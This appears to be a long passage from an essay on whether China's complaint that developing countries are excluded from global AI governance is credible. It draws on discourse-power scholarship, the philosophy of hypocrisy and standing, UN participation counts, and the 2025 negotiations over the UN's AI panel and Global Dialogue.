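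The political scientist Chenchen Zhang (2023), in *Postcolonial nationalism and the global right*, finds similar behaviour in many more countries. Zhang uses "postcolonial nationalism" to mean stories of national identity that draw on a sense of being the victim or subordinate of a dominant outside power, usually the West. Countries that were never colonies can have it too, and it can serve liberation as well as oppression. Zhang argues that leaders in Russia, Turkey and China routinely use criticism of Western dominance as a pretext for repression. In the Philippines, President Rodrigo Duterte used anti-colonial nationalism to answer Western criticism of human rights abuses. The article is a review essay that relies on other scholars' case studies of leaders misusing such language, so it can show that the practice is widespread, but not how many of the governments that use anti-colonial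 language use it in this way.

Zhang has more direct evidence on China. In *Easting the West*, Clyde Yicheng Wang interviewed Zhang in 2026 about a book of the same title, which examines nationalist discussions on Chinese platforms such as Zhihu, a question-and-answer site. Some commentators there complain that European standards of civilisation cast China as barbarian. The complaint is anti-colonial, but many of them want a new hierarchy rather than equality. One influential commentator dismissed feminist and labour movements outside state guidance as tools of Western imperialism.

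This is evidence that such language has an audience in China, but it does not show why Chinese diplomats use it at the UN, because Zhang studied internet users, not officials. Zhang also describes Chinese feminists abroad who organise in solidarity with Palestinians and reject both American double standards and authoritarianism, so criticism of Western dominance does not have to serve the Chinese state.

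The best evidence of intent concerns Russia. The independent news site Meduza (2022) reported, citing sources that included one close to the presidential administration, that the Kremlin planned to position Russia as a global anti-colonial leader through media relations and contact with foreign elites. The sources were anonymous, but Russian leaders' public statements fit the report. Audinet (2025), in *‘Down with neocolonialism!’*, describes a resurgence of anti-colonial rhetoric since the invasion of Ukraine, and *The wretched of the Kremlin* (2026) traces such rhetoric in Russian foreign policy back to 2005. While Russia was fighting to annex parts of Ukraine, which Moscow had once ruled, Putin proclaimed a leading role for Russia in an "anti-colonial movement against unipolar hegemony" (quoted in e-flux, 2024).

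Altınörs, Chacko and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Uses and Abuses of the Anti-Colonial in Global Reactionary Politics* that authoritarian governments can use such language so easily because the liberal order has lost much of its legitimacy, so audiences are receptive to attacks on it as imperialist, whoever makes them.

### Discourse power

No leak like the one Meduza reported has emerged about China's AI diplomacy, but Chinese officials and scholars openly discuss a related idea, *huayuquan*. *Huayu* means speech or discourse, and *quan* can stand for either of two words that sound the same, one meaning "right" and the other "power". Translators therefore usually choose between "the right to speak" and "discourse power". DigiChina's *Lexicon* (2022), from a Stanford University project, also records a looser translation, "seat at the table". The choice matters because others can unjustly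 deny a state its right to speak, whereas states compete for power over what the world talks about.

Stella Chen's *Discourse Power*, an entry in the China Media Project's dictionary, traces how the party came to use the term. In 2000 a commentator in the *People's Daily* used it in an article about the disadvantages of Asian art compared with Western art. The idea became more urgent in 2008, when China faced fierce criticism abroad after unrest in Tibet, and officials and scholars increasingly blamed such criticism on China's weak discourse power. In May 2021 Xi told the Politburo, the party's top decision-making body, that China needed discourse power to match its national strength and international status. He also wanted public opinion abroad to be favourable to China's reform, development and stability.

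Analysts outside China tend to favour the "power" reading. DFRLab's *Chinese discourse power* (2022), published by the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, divides discourse power into the power to speak and the power to be heard, which includes getting audiences to accept the message. The Center for Strategic Translation's *Discursive power* adds that Chinese discussions treat human rights and other liberal ideals as tools for justifying American dominance. Western sceptics see China's appeals to justice in much the same way.

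Chinese authors disagree about the term "discourse power". A writer in the Shanghai newspaper Xinmin (2021) objected to it as a translation, because "power" implies that some states stand above others, while international law treats them as equals. DigiChina quotes Lu Wei, who later ran China's internet regulator, as writing in 2010 that China should ensure that "every country has equal discourse power". It also quotes Zhang Zhizhou, a Beijing professor who argued in 2017 that China has the right to express itself and legitimate channels for doing so, but needs power. Zhang's argument undermines any suggestion that China has no voice, though Zambia may still have none.

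Some Chinese scholars explicitly connect China's search for influence with the position of developing countries. Zhang Chi (2024), who teaches at a university in Shanghai, argues that developing countries, including China, depend on the West for theories, values and channels of communication. Zhang proposes that China increase its own discourse power and so help the others escape this dependence. Zhang Shuyan and Chen Zhimin (2026) of Fudan University apply a similar idea to AI, writing that China, as a "natural member" of the Global South, unites its countries to gain more participation and discourse power. Another Fudan report, by Jiang Tianjiao and colleagues (2026), lists the need to strengthen and expand global influence as one of the forces behind AI cooperation among the BRICS countries, alongside development and security.

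None of the official Chinese texts discussed here presents China's complaint about exclusion from AI governance as a means to influence. Chinese leaders do say that they want influence and that communicating with foreign audiences is a way to get it. But Xi's 2021 remarks were about China's image in general, and the people who link discourse power to AI and the Global South are mostly scholars.

Calling the search for influence a hidden motive is also difficult. According to *Huayuquan speak and be heard*, a chapter from the Australian National University's press, prominent Chinese intellectuals argue that China's lack of influence in international institutions leads to unfair treatment. If the injustice is a lack of influence, gaining influence is the remedy. Similarly, Harriet Taylor's desire for women to have political power did not show that her argument for the vote was insincere.

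China's inconsistency about influence is better evidence of strategy. In 2021 Xi wanted discourse power to match China's strength and status, but in its 2023 AI initiative China called for equal rights for all countries, whatever their size or strength. If influence should match strength, China should have far more of it than Laos. A defender could reply that influence over public opinion is different from a vote in an international organisation, and that in WAICO China accepted the same vote as every other member. That is a fair reply, but it gives small countries little reason to think China wants them to be as influential as itself.

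### What China has done about AI, and what analysts infer

Arindrajit Basu (2026), in *China's Pivot on Global AI*, makes a detailed case for the suspicious reading. Basu, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, argues that China used to seek influence mainly by exporting infrastructure, such as 5G networks and facial recognition systems. It is now also trying to reshape the norms and institutions of AI governance so that they reflect its authoritarian approach at home. The Strategist's *Keep an eye on China’s AI governance offensive*, from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, is blunter and calls China's efforts "largely self-serving". Both combine well-documented acts with claims about what China is trying to achieve:

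| What China has done | What the analyst infers |
|---|---|
| It sponsored the 2024 UN resolution on AI capacity-building, and chairs a group on the subject with Zambia. Basu counts 80 countries and UN entities in the group. | Basu: China supports UN processes partly because it increasingly believes it can control the UN. |
| It proposed WAICO. | Basu: China will probably use WAICO to agree positions first and then coordinate them at the UN. |
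| It set up AI cooperation centres with BRICS and Laos, and runs workshops for developing countries. | Basu: Beijing would probably keep control over how the technology works, and Chinese models might censor users abroad. |
| Xi criticised governments for stretching the idea of national security too far in AI. | The Strategist: Xi was targeting American limits on China's access to technology. |
| Xi promised 5,000 training places and new AI application centres. | The Strategist: China is trying to export norms that disregard human and political rights. |

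The inference about American restrictions is the strongest, since those restrictions obviously hurt China. The Strategist also quotes Henry Gao, a law professor in Singapore, who says that China wants access to foreign models, talent and chips because it needs them at this stage.

The claim about exporting illiberal values has weaker support. The Strategist cites no training course or clause of the WAICO agreement that would have this effect. Basu does describe a mechanism, in which a model trained to avoid discussing the right to protest may avoid it wherever people use the model. This is plausible, but many Chinese models are free to download, and skilled users can retrain them.

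If Basu's prediction about WAICO is right, its members will start to take the same positions at the UN, but the organisation is too new for anyone to check. In August, after Basu wrote, Magliveras described WAICO's equal voting rules, which count somewhat against the idea that China designed the organisation to control it directly. They don't rule out influence through money, staff or dependence on Chinese technology.

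Basu's May 2026 judgement that developing countries had not backed the new institutions China proposed also became outdated two months later, when some of them signed the WAICO agreement. Most did not sign, which fits Basu's broader view that wholesale agreement with China is unlikely. The Strategist likewise points to the treaty on weapons in outer space that China and Russia proposed in 2008 and revised in 2014, which attracted few supporters. But weak support only indicates how well a strategy is working, and a state can have strategic motives and still fail.

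The analysts aren't neutral either. The Strategist's article ends by urging liberal powers to strengthen AI governance before China can write the rules, and the Australian defence department helps fund the institute that publishes it. Having an interest in the outcome doesn't make either the article or China wrong.

### Objections to the suspicious reading

Proof of a strategic motive would not show that the complaint of exclusion is false. The UN's advisory body found much the same exclusion without relying on China's word. A state seeking allies has good reason to choose a true complaint, because potential allies will already have noticed the problem. Similarly, Basu says the United States shaped internet governance to reflect democratic values and benefit Western companies, but those motives alone do not show that the arguments for an open internet were bad.

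Suspicion is more useful for judging the other two parts of China's claim. When China says what other countries want, its audience has to rely partly on its word, and its interests are a reason to ask those countries directly. Whether WAICO is a good remedy depends on what China does in future, and its motives are some evidence of what it will do.

The suspicious reading can also become impossible to refute. Critics would have called it a power grab if China had given itself a veto in WAICO, and since it did not, they can call the equal votes a clever way to attract members. Sceptics could avoid this by saying in advance what would change their minds. It would be informative, for example, if WAICO's members outvoted China on something important and China then complied.

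In an essay republished by The Wire, an Indian news site, Kira Huju, a scholar of international relations at the London School of Economics, raises a different problem, that of who is expressing the suspicion. Huju harshly criticises the governments involved, and calls politicians who present authoritarian politics as liberation from the West "postcolonial populists". In India, for instance, Hindu nationalists date colonial rule from the Mughal courts of the sixteenth century instead of the arrival of the British East India Company, so that hostility to Muslims can pass as decolonisation.

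Yet Huju gives critics three reasons for caution. People in the Global North who try to control how others use anti-colonial arguments can appear to be seeking dominance again. Formerly colonised peoples must be free to make choices that don't fit other people's idea of emancipation, since a freedom to make only approved choices would mean little. And critics cannot object to nationalism as such, because nationalist movements in the twentieth century won greater equality for formerly colonised countries.

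The first two cautions apply to some of what Western analysts write about AI. The Strategist tells developing countries that they "should not be fooled" by Xi. But the foreign ministries of Brazil, Indonesia and Kenya can notice China's interests, and these countries may have signed the WAICO agreement because they expected to gain from it anyway. Treating a signature as proof of gullibility comes close to the prejudice that Fricker describes. Basu avoids this by describing developing countries as open to working with several powers at once to pursue their own digital development.

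Huju rejects projects that point to old injustices while excluding and repressing people, but does not conclude that outsiders should keep quiet. Huju returns to decolonial theory's original aim of questioning unfair power structures for the sake of greater emancipation. An AI organisation in which Laos has the same vote as China only partly meets that standard. It reduces one inequality between states, but it does not help a Laotian journalist whose government censors the news. China's 2023 principle that AI suppliers should obey the laws of the countries they sell to could make the journalist's position worse.

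## The view that a complaint should be judged apart from who makes it

Anyone can check whether developing countries are missing from AI governance by looking at membership lists, invitations and agendas. These records would be the same if China had never complained. On this view, hearers should check the complaint of exclusion against them, and the Chinese government's treatment of its critics cannot make the complaint false.

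The view is right that a complaint's truth does not depend on who makes it. But hearers also have to decide what to believe, and few of them have read the membership lists. Someone who first learns of the exclusion from a Chinese diplomat has to decide how far to trust the diplomat, and China's record matters to that decision. Hearers can therefore judge the complaint apart from who makes it only if they have other evidence.

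### Where a claim comes from, and "you do it too"

Philosophers call it the genetic fallacy when someone rejects a belief merely because of where it came from. Maarten Boudry, a philosopher of science, gives an example in *Why the Genetic Fallacy is Not a Fallacy* (Blog of the APA, 2021). Nazi Germany was the first country to ban smoking in public, and German scientists were among the first to link smoking with cancer. When Western countries considered bans much later, the tobacco industry brought up this history. The history was irrelevant because there is overwhelming independent evidence that smoking is harmful.

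But Boudry thinks that a belief's origins often matter. At a séance, a cup spells out messages on a Ouija board, and scientists explain this by tiny muscle movements that the participants make without noticing. The explanation doesn't strictly prove that there are no ghosts, but it removes the participants' only reason for believing in them. According to Boudry, people can ignore the origin of a belief only if they have solid independent grounds for it. If China's word were the only evidence of exclusion, China's motives would be a good reason to withhold belief.

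China's motives would still not be a reason to think its complaint false. Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, distinguishes unreliable sources from "anti-reliable" ones, which produce false beliefs more often than true ones. A magic eight-ball, a toy that gives random answers to yes-or-no questions, is unreliable but still right about half the time. Klement also imagines a politician who adopts a position on gun control only because a study showed that she would otherwise lose the election. Her motive does not show that her position is wrong. Likewise, China's interest in complaining makes its word weak evidence of exclusion, but hearers would need evidence that China's complaints are usually false before concluding that this one is.

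Klement adds that the origin of a belief can support it more easily than it can discredit it. Someone with good eyesight who sees a cat on a mat in broad daylight is probably right that the cat is there. Similarly, if a delegate from Laos says her government received no invitation to a summit, the most likely explanation is that none came. Her account of how others treated Laos is therefore better evidence than China's account of it.

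A related reply is the *tu quoque*, Latin for "you too". Aikin (2008), in *Tu Quoque Arguments and the Significance of Hypocrisy*, discusses a son who responds to his father's advice not to smoke by pointing out that the father smokes. This doesn't show that smoking is safe, but Aikin argues that it can be a fair challenge to the father's authority, because people who regularly ignore their own advice may not believe it. It can also be evidence that the advice can't be followed in practice. For the challenge to work, the behaviour must be habitual and fairly recent, and the circumstances must be similar. A child with a 7.30 bedtime can't fairly challenge a father who stays up later, because adults need less sleep.

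It is an error to answer "Zambia has no seat" with "China censors its critics", because China's censorship does not change whether Zambia has a seat. The same reply is reasonable when China asks for trust, for instance if it promises that small members of WAICO will be free to disagree with it. A Chinese diplomat could respond that running a country differs from sharing decisions among countries. That is partly true, but a government that punishes disagreement at home may well dislike it abroad.

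People often use the charge of hypocrisy to end a discussion. *Hypocrisy in Politics* (O'Brien and Whelan, 2022) describes the campaign to remove a statue of the imperialist Cecil Rhodes at Oxford. One campaigner held a Rhodes scholarship, and some opponents treated this as enough to show that the statue should stay. O'Brien and Whelan think we can learn little, if anything, about the merits of a claim from the hypocrisy of the person making it. They note one partial dissent from Isserow and Klein (2017), who suggest in *Hypocrisy and Moral Authority* that hypocrisy can cast doubt on the speaker's judgement about the matter. O'Brien and Whelan are writing about politicians in liberal democracies, but diplomats can make the same mistake. A Western official who responds to a count of absent countries by talking about Chinese prisons has not addressed the count, even if the official is right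 about the prisons.

### Whether hypocrites lose the right to blame

A critic could accept all this and still object that China has no right to complain. Philosophers call this right "standing", and a speaker can lack it while telling the truth. Fritz and Miller, in *Hypocrisy and the Standing to Blame*, imagine that Jeff and Kate both cheat on the entrance test for American law schools. When Jeff reproaches Kate, she asks who he is to blame her. Kate deserves blame, but Jeff seems to have no right to blame her.

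In a 2010 article that Fritz and Miller discuss, R. Jay Wallace argued that everyone has an interest in being safe from moral criticism. In his view, people who blame others owe it to them to accept criticism for the same faults. Hypocrites shield themselves from that criticism, and so treat other people's interests as less important than their own.

Fritz and Miller also start from the equality of persons, but argue differently. They define a hypocrite as someone who is guilty of breaking a norm and is disposed to blame others, but not himself, for breaking it, without any good reason for the difference. Such a person implicitly denies that people are equals under the norm. But on their account, people have a right to blame each other only because they are equals, so the hypocrite forfeits his right by rejecting its basis, much as a son who disowns his family cannot return years later to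 demand his inheritance. He loses the right only for the norm in question, so a history of bar fights would not stop him from blaming someone else for cheating. He regains it once he is as ready to blame himself as he is to blame others.

Macalester Bell rejected such conditions on who may blame others in a 2013 essay. People are often mean, petty or arrogant when they blame others, yet nobody thinks they lose the right to do it, and Bell asks why hypocrisy should be different. She argues that blame can be instructive whoever it comes from, because "we can learn from the morally corrupt". And if people lost their standing to blame because of past wrongdoing, hardly anyone could blame others.

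Fritz and Miller reply to the first point that an arrogant person may still hold himself to the norm he applies to others, while a hypocrite does not. They think Bell's second point confuses the value of blame with the right to blame, and that the third misdescribes their condition, since past wrongdoing alone doesn't make someone a hypocrite. More recently, *Why the Moral Equality Account of Hypocrisy Does Not Fail After All* (2024) defends equality-based explanations against philosophers who think hypocrites lose their standing for another reason.

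This dispute has limited bearing on whether to believe a complaint. Fritz and Miller agree that the hypocrite's target may deserve the blame. They also allow that it can be right for someone who lacks the standing to blame to do so anyway, if the consequences of not blaming would be dire enough.

### Whether a censoring state can complain

These arguments are about persons, not states. The nearest equivalent to the equality of persons is the sovereign equality of states, a UN Charter principle that China often invokes. By analogy, a government would lose the right to complain of unequal treatment if it treated other governments unequally and saw nothing wrong with that.

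Under this test, China's foreign policy matters more than its censorship. Taiwan attended the World Health Organization's annual assembly as an observer until 2016, but Beijing's opposition has kept it out since. Beijing would answer that Taiwan is not a state, but the exclusion leaves more than 20 million people without a delegate of their own. China also imposed export controls on rare earths in 2025, which makes it awkward for China to object in principle to American controls on chips.

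Whether censorship matters depends on the norm behind the complaint. Fritz and Miller understand norms fairly broadly, so cheating on a spelling quiz breaks the same norm as cheating on the law school test. A government can censor its newspapers without breaking the norm that a few states should not make rules for all the others, but it constantly breaks the norm that people should have a say in decisions that seriously affect them. China's official texts mostly appeal to the equality of states. But the most persuasive reason for giving Zambia a say is that AI will affect Zambians, and a censoring government that relies on this reason can be asked why it doesn't apply the same reason to its own citizens.

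Censoring its citizens therefore does not disqualify a government from complaining that other governments have left it out, but it has no standing to complain that nobody listens to those citizens. When it complains on behalf of other countries, its standing depends on who it says is missing. China, for example, can object that Zambia's government has no seat, although it would need Zambia's permission to speak on its behalf. It is in a poor position to criticize the United States for ignoring Zambian farmers while it silences Chinese ones.

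Fritz and Miller extend their argument to people who make unjustified exceptions for others, such as a mother who scolds one son but not the other for the same fault. A state that condemned exclusion by its rivals but overlooked exclusion by its friends would therefore also lose standing to complain. So would Western governments that criticise censorship in China but not in allied countries.

The philosopher Patrick Todd defends a stricter rule, that people should criticise others by a standard only if they do better on it themselves. China might pass if the standard is openness to other states, since any state can apply to join WAICO and the G7 has only seven members. But if the standard is letting people speak, China would fail against most of the countries it criticises.

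The question of standing arises only when a speaker reproaches someone. A diplomat who merely reports how many countries are missing from a set of agreements blames nobody, and so does not need standing.

### Evidence that does not depend on China

The most useful evidence is a count by the UN's advisory body in its 2024 report. The seven non-UN initiatives it examined were the AI principles of the G20 and of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries; the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention; ministerial statements by the G7 and the Global Partnership on AI; and the declarations from the AI summits at Bletchley Park in 2023 and Seoul in 2024. Of the UN's 193 members, 118 had joined none of the seven. They were very unevenly spread across the UN's regional groups:

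| Regional group | Members | In none of the seven |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 54 | 48 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 54 | 44 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 25 |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 1 |
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 0 |

China is not among the 118, because it had endorsed the G20 principles and the Bletchley declaration. It complains mostly about the exclusion of other countries. China therefore cannot cite its own absence as evidence, but this doesn't make the complaint any less true.

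The count has some weaknesses. The advisory body also reported that seven countries had joined all seven initiatives, but these were the members of the G7, and only they could have joined all seven because the sample included a G7 statement. The body left out regional agreements, two General Assembly resolutions, and the 2021 recommendation on AI ethics from UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture. So the 118 countries have not been absent from every international text on AI. The Moroccan envoy who gave the same figure was probably repeating this count, in which case the statement adds no new evidence.

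The figure is also out of date. In February 2026 India hosted the first summit in this series held in the Global South. By March, 92 countries had signed the summit's declaration, according to a May 2026 brief from the South Centre. Only 75 countries had joined any of the advisory body's seven initiatives, so if all the signatories are UN members, at least 17 of them must be among the 118 that had joined none. Counting the Indian declaration would therefore reduce the 118 to at most 101, and perhaps far fewer.

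However, a country can sign a declaration without having shaped it. In *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda* (2026), Research ICT Africa credits the summit with wider participation and a focus on development, but asks what the signatures mean for governance led by the Global South. Lillian Nalwoga, writing for an African digital-policy organisation, is more critical. She says African voices were largely absent from the high-level sessions and only two African heads of state came, from Mauritius and Seychelles. India, the host, is a democracy that had promised inclusion, so this kind of exclusion can happen without a rich Western country controlling access.

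The academic evidence covers which issues are discussed as well as who takes part. Okolo and Raji write that frameworks such as the EU's AI Act and the OECD principles are gaining momentum without most developing countries. They also describe an African Union strategy from July 2024 that shows what those countries might have added. One of its four categories of risk is environmental, and covers electronic waste, carbon emissions and the threat data centres pose to water supplies. Another is risk to African values, including the loss of indigenous knowledge. The EU's law, by contrast, sorts AI systems by how dangerous they are. African governments therefore had their own views to contribute, and their absence from the main agreements means a loss of information as well as status.

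Okolo and Raji treat China as an exception among developing countries because it has so much computing power and expertise, and they count its companies among those that dominate AI. The South Centre also argues that the many high-level events on AI have marginalised developing countries' priorities, but China is a member of the Centre, so the Centre's support carries less weight here.

None of this proves that anyone deliberately excluded the missing countries. Surasky (2025), in *Politics, Technology, and Trade*, points out that some delegations are virtually absent from AI negotiations even at the UN, where every member has a seat. A country may stay away because it has three diplomats in Geneva, because it has more urgent problems, or because nobody invited it. The G7 is closed to new members in practice, but some countries outside the OECD have adopted the OECD's AI principles. The evidence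 that countries are absent is therefore very strong, while the evidence that others excluded them is good for some forums and weak for others.

Civil-society networks from developing countries make a similar complaint, and clearly not for Beijing's benefit. Before the Global Dialogue in July 2026, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance issued a joint statement. Lean (2026), in *Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance*, describes both as networks of groups concerned with digital rights and justice. CIPESA (2026), the organisation Nalwoga writes for, has the full text on its website. The networks say that a handful of American and Chinese companies control over 90 per cent of the world's AI data-centre capacity, while communities in the South supply minerals, land, water and badly paid labour "without the voice and power to shape and benefit from this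 paradigm". They say the many summits on AI governance have failed to deal with any of this.

The statement mentions companies by nationality but does not single out any government, though some of its demands would restrict governments. The networks want a worldwide moratorium on the sale and use of remote biometric recognition, social scoring, spyware and AI-driven autonomous weapons, whose main users include police forces, armies and intelligence agencies. The Chinese government seems very unlikely to ask for such a moratorium.

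### The same sentence from three speakers

Suppose three speakers at the Global Dialogue each say, "A handful of countries are making the rules for AI, and most developing countries have no say in them." The first speaks for China. The second speaks for Uruguay, a small democracy that delivered the joint statement of the G77 and China at the real meeting. The third speaks for the Global Digital Justice Forum.

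A listener who knows the UN's count has about the same reason to believe the sentence whichever country says it. A listener who doesn't know the count should give more weight to Uruguay, which has less to gain than China and can describe what a small delegation experiences. This difference mostly disappears once the listener looks up the figures, though some of it remains on points the figures don't cover. For example, if the Chinese speaker adds that American export controls are the main cause of the exclusion, China's interest in having those controls lifted is a good reason to ask for other evidence.

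The claim to speak for others depends much more on who makes it. Uruguay has the G77's authorisation when it speaks for the bloc, so it credibly represents the member governments. But many of those governments did not win free elections, and Uruguay's own democracy gives their citizens no say. China has no such mandate when it speaks alone, except perhaps from the countries that have joined WAICO. The Forum's speaker represents member organisations that nobody elected. The networks end their joint statement by invoking "the people of the South", but it would be difficult to show that billions of people agree with them.

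The third speaker may also mean something different by the sentence. China and Uruguay mean that governments are missing, while the joint statement refers to communities, such as people who live near mines or label data for AI companies. A membership list is poor evidence of whether these communities were included, since a country could sign all seven initiatives that the UN body examined without consulting anyone who works in a mine. Listeners would need to know who took part in national consultations and whose evidence negotiators used.

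Each speaker proposes a different remedy. China offers WAICO. Before the meeting, the G77 had asked for travel money and for attention to the UN's central role. The Global Digital Justice Forum wants "common but differentiated responsibilities", a principle from climate agreements that gives every country duties, with greater ones for those that did more to cause the problem or can afford more. In its May submission, *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), the Forum also asked for protection of traditional and indigenous knowledge. The two networks together propose a publicly owned computing facility that researchers in developing countries could use.

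A speaker's record matters in judging a proposed remedy mainly when the speaker would run it. China hosts WAICO and is likely to have great influence there, so how China treats disagreement affects what members can expect. The Forum would probably not run the computing facility it proposes, so its record matters less than who would pay for the facility and who would decide which researchers can use it.

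### A true complaint can help to sell a bad remedy

The main objection to judging the complaint separately is that diplomats present it together with a proposal, which may be bad even if the complaint is right. If officials from developing countries hear China describe their exclusion accurately, they may trust it more about WAICO than they should. Other governments that publicly agree with the complaint may also help China, because audiences will hear them as endorsing the proposal too. On this argument, it is safer to treat the complaint with suspicion from the beginning.

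The objection is right about how persuasion works, but suspicion of the complaint is a bad defence against it, because a self-interested complaint can still be true. A Western official who denies that developing countries are missing from AI governance will lose the argument to anyone who has the UN's figures, and will make China look like the only power that cares. It would be better to agree that these countries are missing and look for other proposals to include them. Officials who worry about seeming to endorse China can cite the UN's advisory body or the African Union instead.

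The remedy must then be judged separately, partly by whether it reaches the countries that the evidence of exclusion shows were missing. WAICO reaches some of them. By the end of July 2026, at least 13 African countries had signed its founding agreement. At least seven of these had joined none of the initiatives in the UN's count, since only six African countries had joined any. But a seat in WAICO does not give these countries a say in G7 or OECD decisions. They will also need to be able to put subjects on WAICO's agenda and to disagree with China without losing its help.

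A small foreign ministry may not have the staff to examine every proposal in this way. It could reasonably use China's record as a shortcut to predict how China will run an organisation. But it does not need a shortcut to judge the complaint, because it already knows which meetings it could not attend.

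## The view that the claim belongs to people and not to their governments

On this view, the complaint about exclusion belongs to people because they are the ones who suffer when others make the rules for AI without them. A foreign ministry knows which meetings its diplomats missed, but it may know much less about how an imported AI system treats a farmer who applies for a loan, and in some countries it would be risky for the farmer to complain. A government can therefore make the complaint on people's behalf only if they are free to object when it misrepresents them. A government that silences its critics fails that condition, even if everything it says about unfair forums is true.

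### Who gets into the room

In *Being-in-the-Room Privilege*, the philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò describes a phone conversation with Helen, a freelance journalist. Helen had abandoned a story because she is not Black, and offered it to Táíwò, who is. But Táíwò was a university professor who had not grown up in the kind of poor, segregated neighbourhood she had in mind. He writes that if he had, he and Helen would probably not have been on the phone.

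American immigration law has favoured skilled workers since 1965, which helped Táíwò's parents enter the country and do well. Their position helped him get into advanced classes at school, which helped him get into university. Each step made people more likely to ask him about poor Black Americans and made his life less like theirs. Táíwò argues that people generally reach positions of influence in this way, so the members of a disadvantaged group who reach them are often unlike the rest of the group. He argues that routinely deferring to these members leads to elite capture, in which a group's most advantaged people control its agendas and resources.

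Táíwò grants that deference is often an improvement on what came before, since the person deferred to may well know more than anyone else in the room. He objects that it does not address who gets into the room.

He is writing about activists and academics, but his argument also applies to diplomats. A UN delegate usually has a degree, speaks a foreign language and has the approval of superiors in the capital. A Kenyan delegate probably knows more about Kenya than a French one does, and on many points the French delegate should defer to her. But she is not a typical Kenyan, and someone who labels data for an AI company in Nairobi may have different complaints.

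Officials can also be wrong about the people they serve. When residents of Flint, Michigan, complained about discoloured, foul-smelling tap water in 2014, the state's environment department insisted that it was safe. The emergency manager who oversaw the switch to the new water source was African-American, like many of the people it poisoned. Residents then tested their water with independent scientists and proved the department wrong. Táíwò presents this as a better model than deference, because the residents organised their own effort instead of waiting for someone to represent them in existing institutions.

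Elite capture can happen in a democracy, as it did in Michigan, but repression makes it much harder to correct. The people of Flint could talk to reporters and publish their results. Where a government can jail people for doing that, outsiders have little chance of learning that its account of those people's lives is wrong.

### What would entitle a state to speak for people who did not choose it

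Linda Alcoff's essay *The Problem of Speaking for Others*, from the early 1990s, includes a case in which one country's government spoke for another country's people. In 1989 Manuel Noriega, Panama's military ruler, overturned an election that the opposition appeared to have won easily. US President George H. W. Bush said that the Panamanian people wanted democracy and Noriega's removal, and he invaded that December. Bush was probably right about what most voters wanted, but they had not chosen him to speak for them, and the invasion killed hundreds of Panamanians.

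Alcoff allows people to speak for others in some cases, since a rule against it would abandon those who cannot safely speak. But she wants them to examine why they want to speak, how their own position affects what they say, whether they are accountable for it, and what their words are likely to do. When China speaks for people in Laos, it does badly on accountability, because Laotians cannot remove or correct it. It might do better on effects if its advocacy brings computing power to Laos that the country would not otherwise get.

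The political theorist Michael Saward developed a more exact test in a 2006 article and a 2010 book, both called *The Representative Claim*. Saward notes that many kinds of people claim to represent others without being elected. The singer Bono, for example, said that he represented many Africans who had no voice, and admitted that they had not asked him to. Saward argues that anyone who makes such a claim also offers a picture of the group. China describes a Global South that wants technology and objects to sanctions, and people who live there may or may not recognise themselves in that description.

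Saward thinks an unelected speaker can represent people legitimately, at least provisionally, if there is evidence that they accept the speaker's claim to represent them, and if they can hear rival claims and object. A government that jails objectors may be popular, but its citizens' silence is not evidence that it is.

China could still support its claim under this test, because many people in other developing countries are free to accept or reject it. Brazil, Kenya and South Africa normally require their legislatures to approve treaties, so an open debate there on the WAICO agreement would let objectors be heard. But approval in Brazil, for example, would only be evidence of support for joining an organisation, which falls far short of authorising China to speak for Brazilians.

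### The 2025 negotiation over the UN's AI bodies

In September 2024 the UN General Assembly agreed to create a scientific panel on AI and the Global Dialogue. From January to August 2025, the ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain led talks on how the two would work. In these talks, governments of developing countries asked for their own inclusion and had to decide how far to include everyone else.

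The drafts changed considerably. "Stakeholders" here means civil society, companies, academics and technical experts.

| Text (2025) | Choosing the panel | Stakeholders' part in the Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Elements paper, 28 February | Open nominations, with a selection committee | A track of their own, connected to the governments' track |
| Zero draft, 19 March | Stakeholders and states nominate 20 experts, and the Secretary-General appoints them; the General Assembly elects 40 advisers | Open to "relevant stakeholders" |
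| First revision, 15 May | A committee appoints all 40 members; the Secretary-General picks half the committee and governments the other half | Thematic discussions, and consultation on the summary |
| Second and third revisions, June | The Secretary-General proposes 40 names, considering nominations from states "and other nominations"; the Assembly appoints them | A plenary meeting; no promise of consultation on the summary |
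| Fourth revision, 17 July | The same, but with no instruction to consider anyone's nominations | A plenary meeting, and the chance to endorse a declaration that governments negotiate |
| Resolution 79/325, 26 August | The same, but with "due consideration" for states' nominations only | A plenary meeting; governments take their contributions into account |

In February the G77, the bloc of developing countries, asked for a panel modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), with a plenary of government representatives above the scientists. In March, responding to the UN's *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), it "strongly" rejected a selection committee. It also rejected the idea that the Dialogue's two tracks should be "connected". Governments would lead on policy, and academia, industry and civil society would provide "technical and ethical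 insights".

The IPCC comparison is a reasonable defence. Governments approve the summaries of IPCC reports line by line, which makes it hard for them to disown the findings later, and rich democracies accept the arrangement. The case for separate tracks is weaker, because someone wrongly cut off by a welfare algorithm knows something about policy as well as ethics.

In Derechos Digitales' *Joint Letter on the AI Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025), seven civil society groups argued that even the zero draft centred too much on governments. It gave civil society no structured role in either the panel or the dialogue, they said, and made only ambiguous references to stakeholders. The groups had few chances to make this case in person. The timetable on the UN's *AI Panel and Dialogue* page lists twelve meetings with member states and two with stakeholders, the second of which is described as an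 "information session".

The first revision of the draft UN resolution on the scientific panel on AI came closest to giving both sides what they wanted. According to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*, it included both the appointment committee and a "Plenary on AI", a new body under the General Assembly that would discuss the panel's work. The second revision, issued on 4 June (UN, 2025), had neither. *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025), by the London-based digital rights group Global Partners Digital, called it "a clear regression" because states would dominate appointments. The G77 and China would not support it either. They wanted more help for developing countries and, in Global Partners Digital's reading, a process centred on member states.

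On 17 July the two ambassadors, Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025), sent out the fourth revision under a silence procedure, so the text would stand unless a government objected by one o'clock the next day. The Assembly adopted a different text in August, so a government presumably did object. The July draft (UN, 2025) would have let stakeholders endorse a declaration. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) replaced the declaration with consultations among governments, and restored consideration only for nominations from states.

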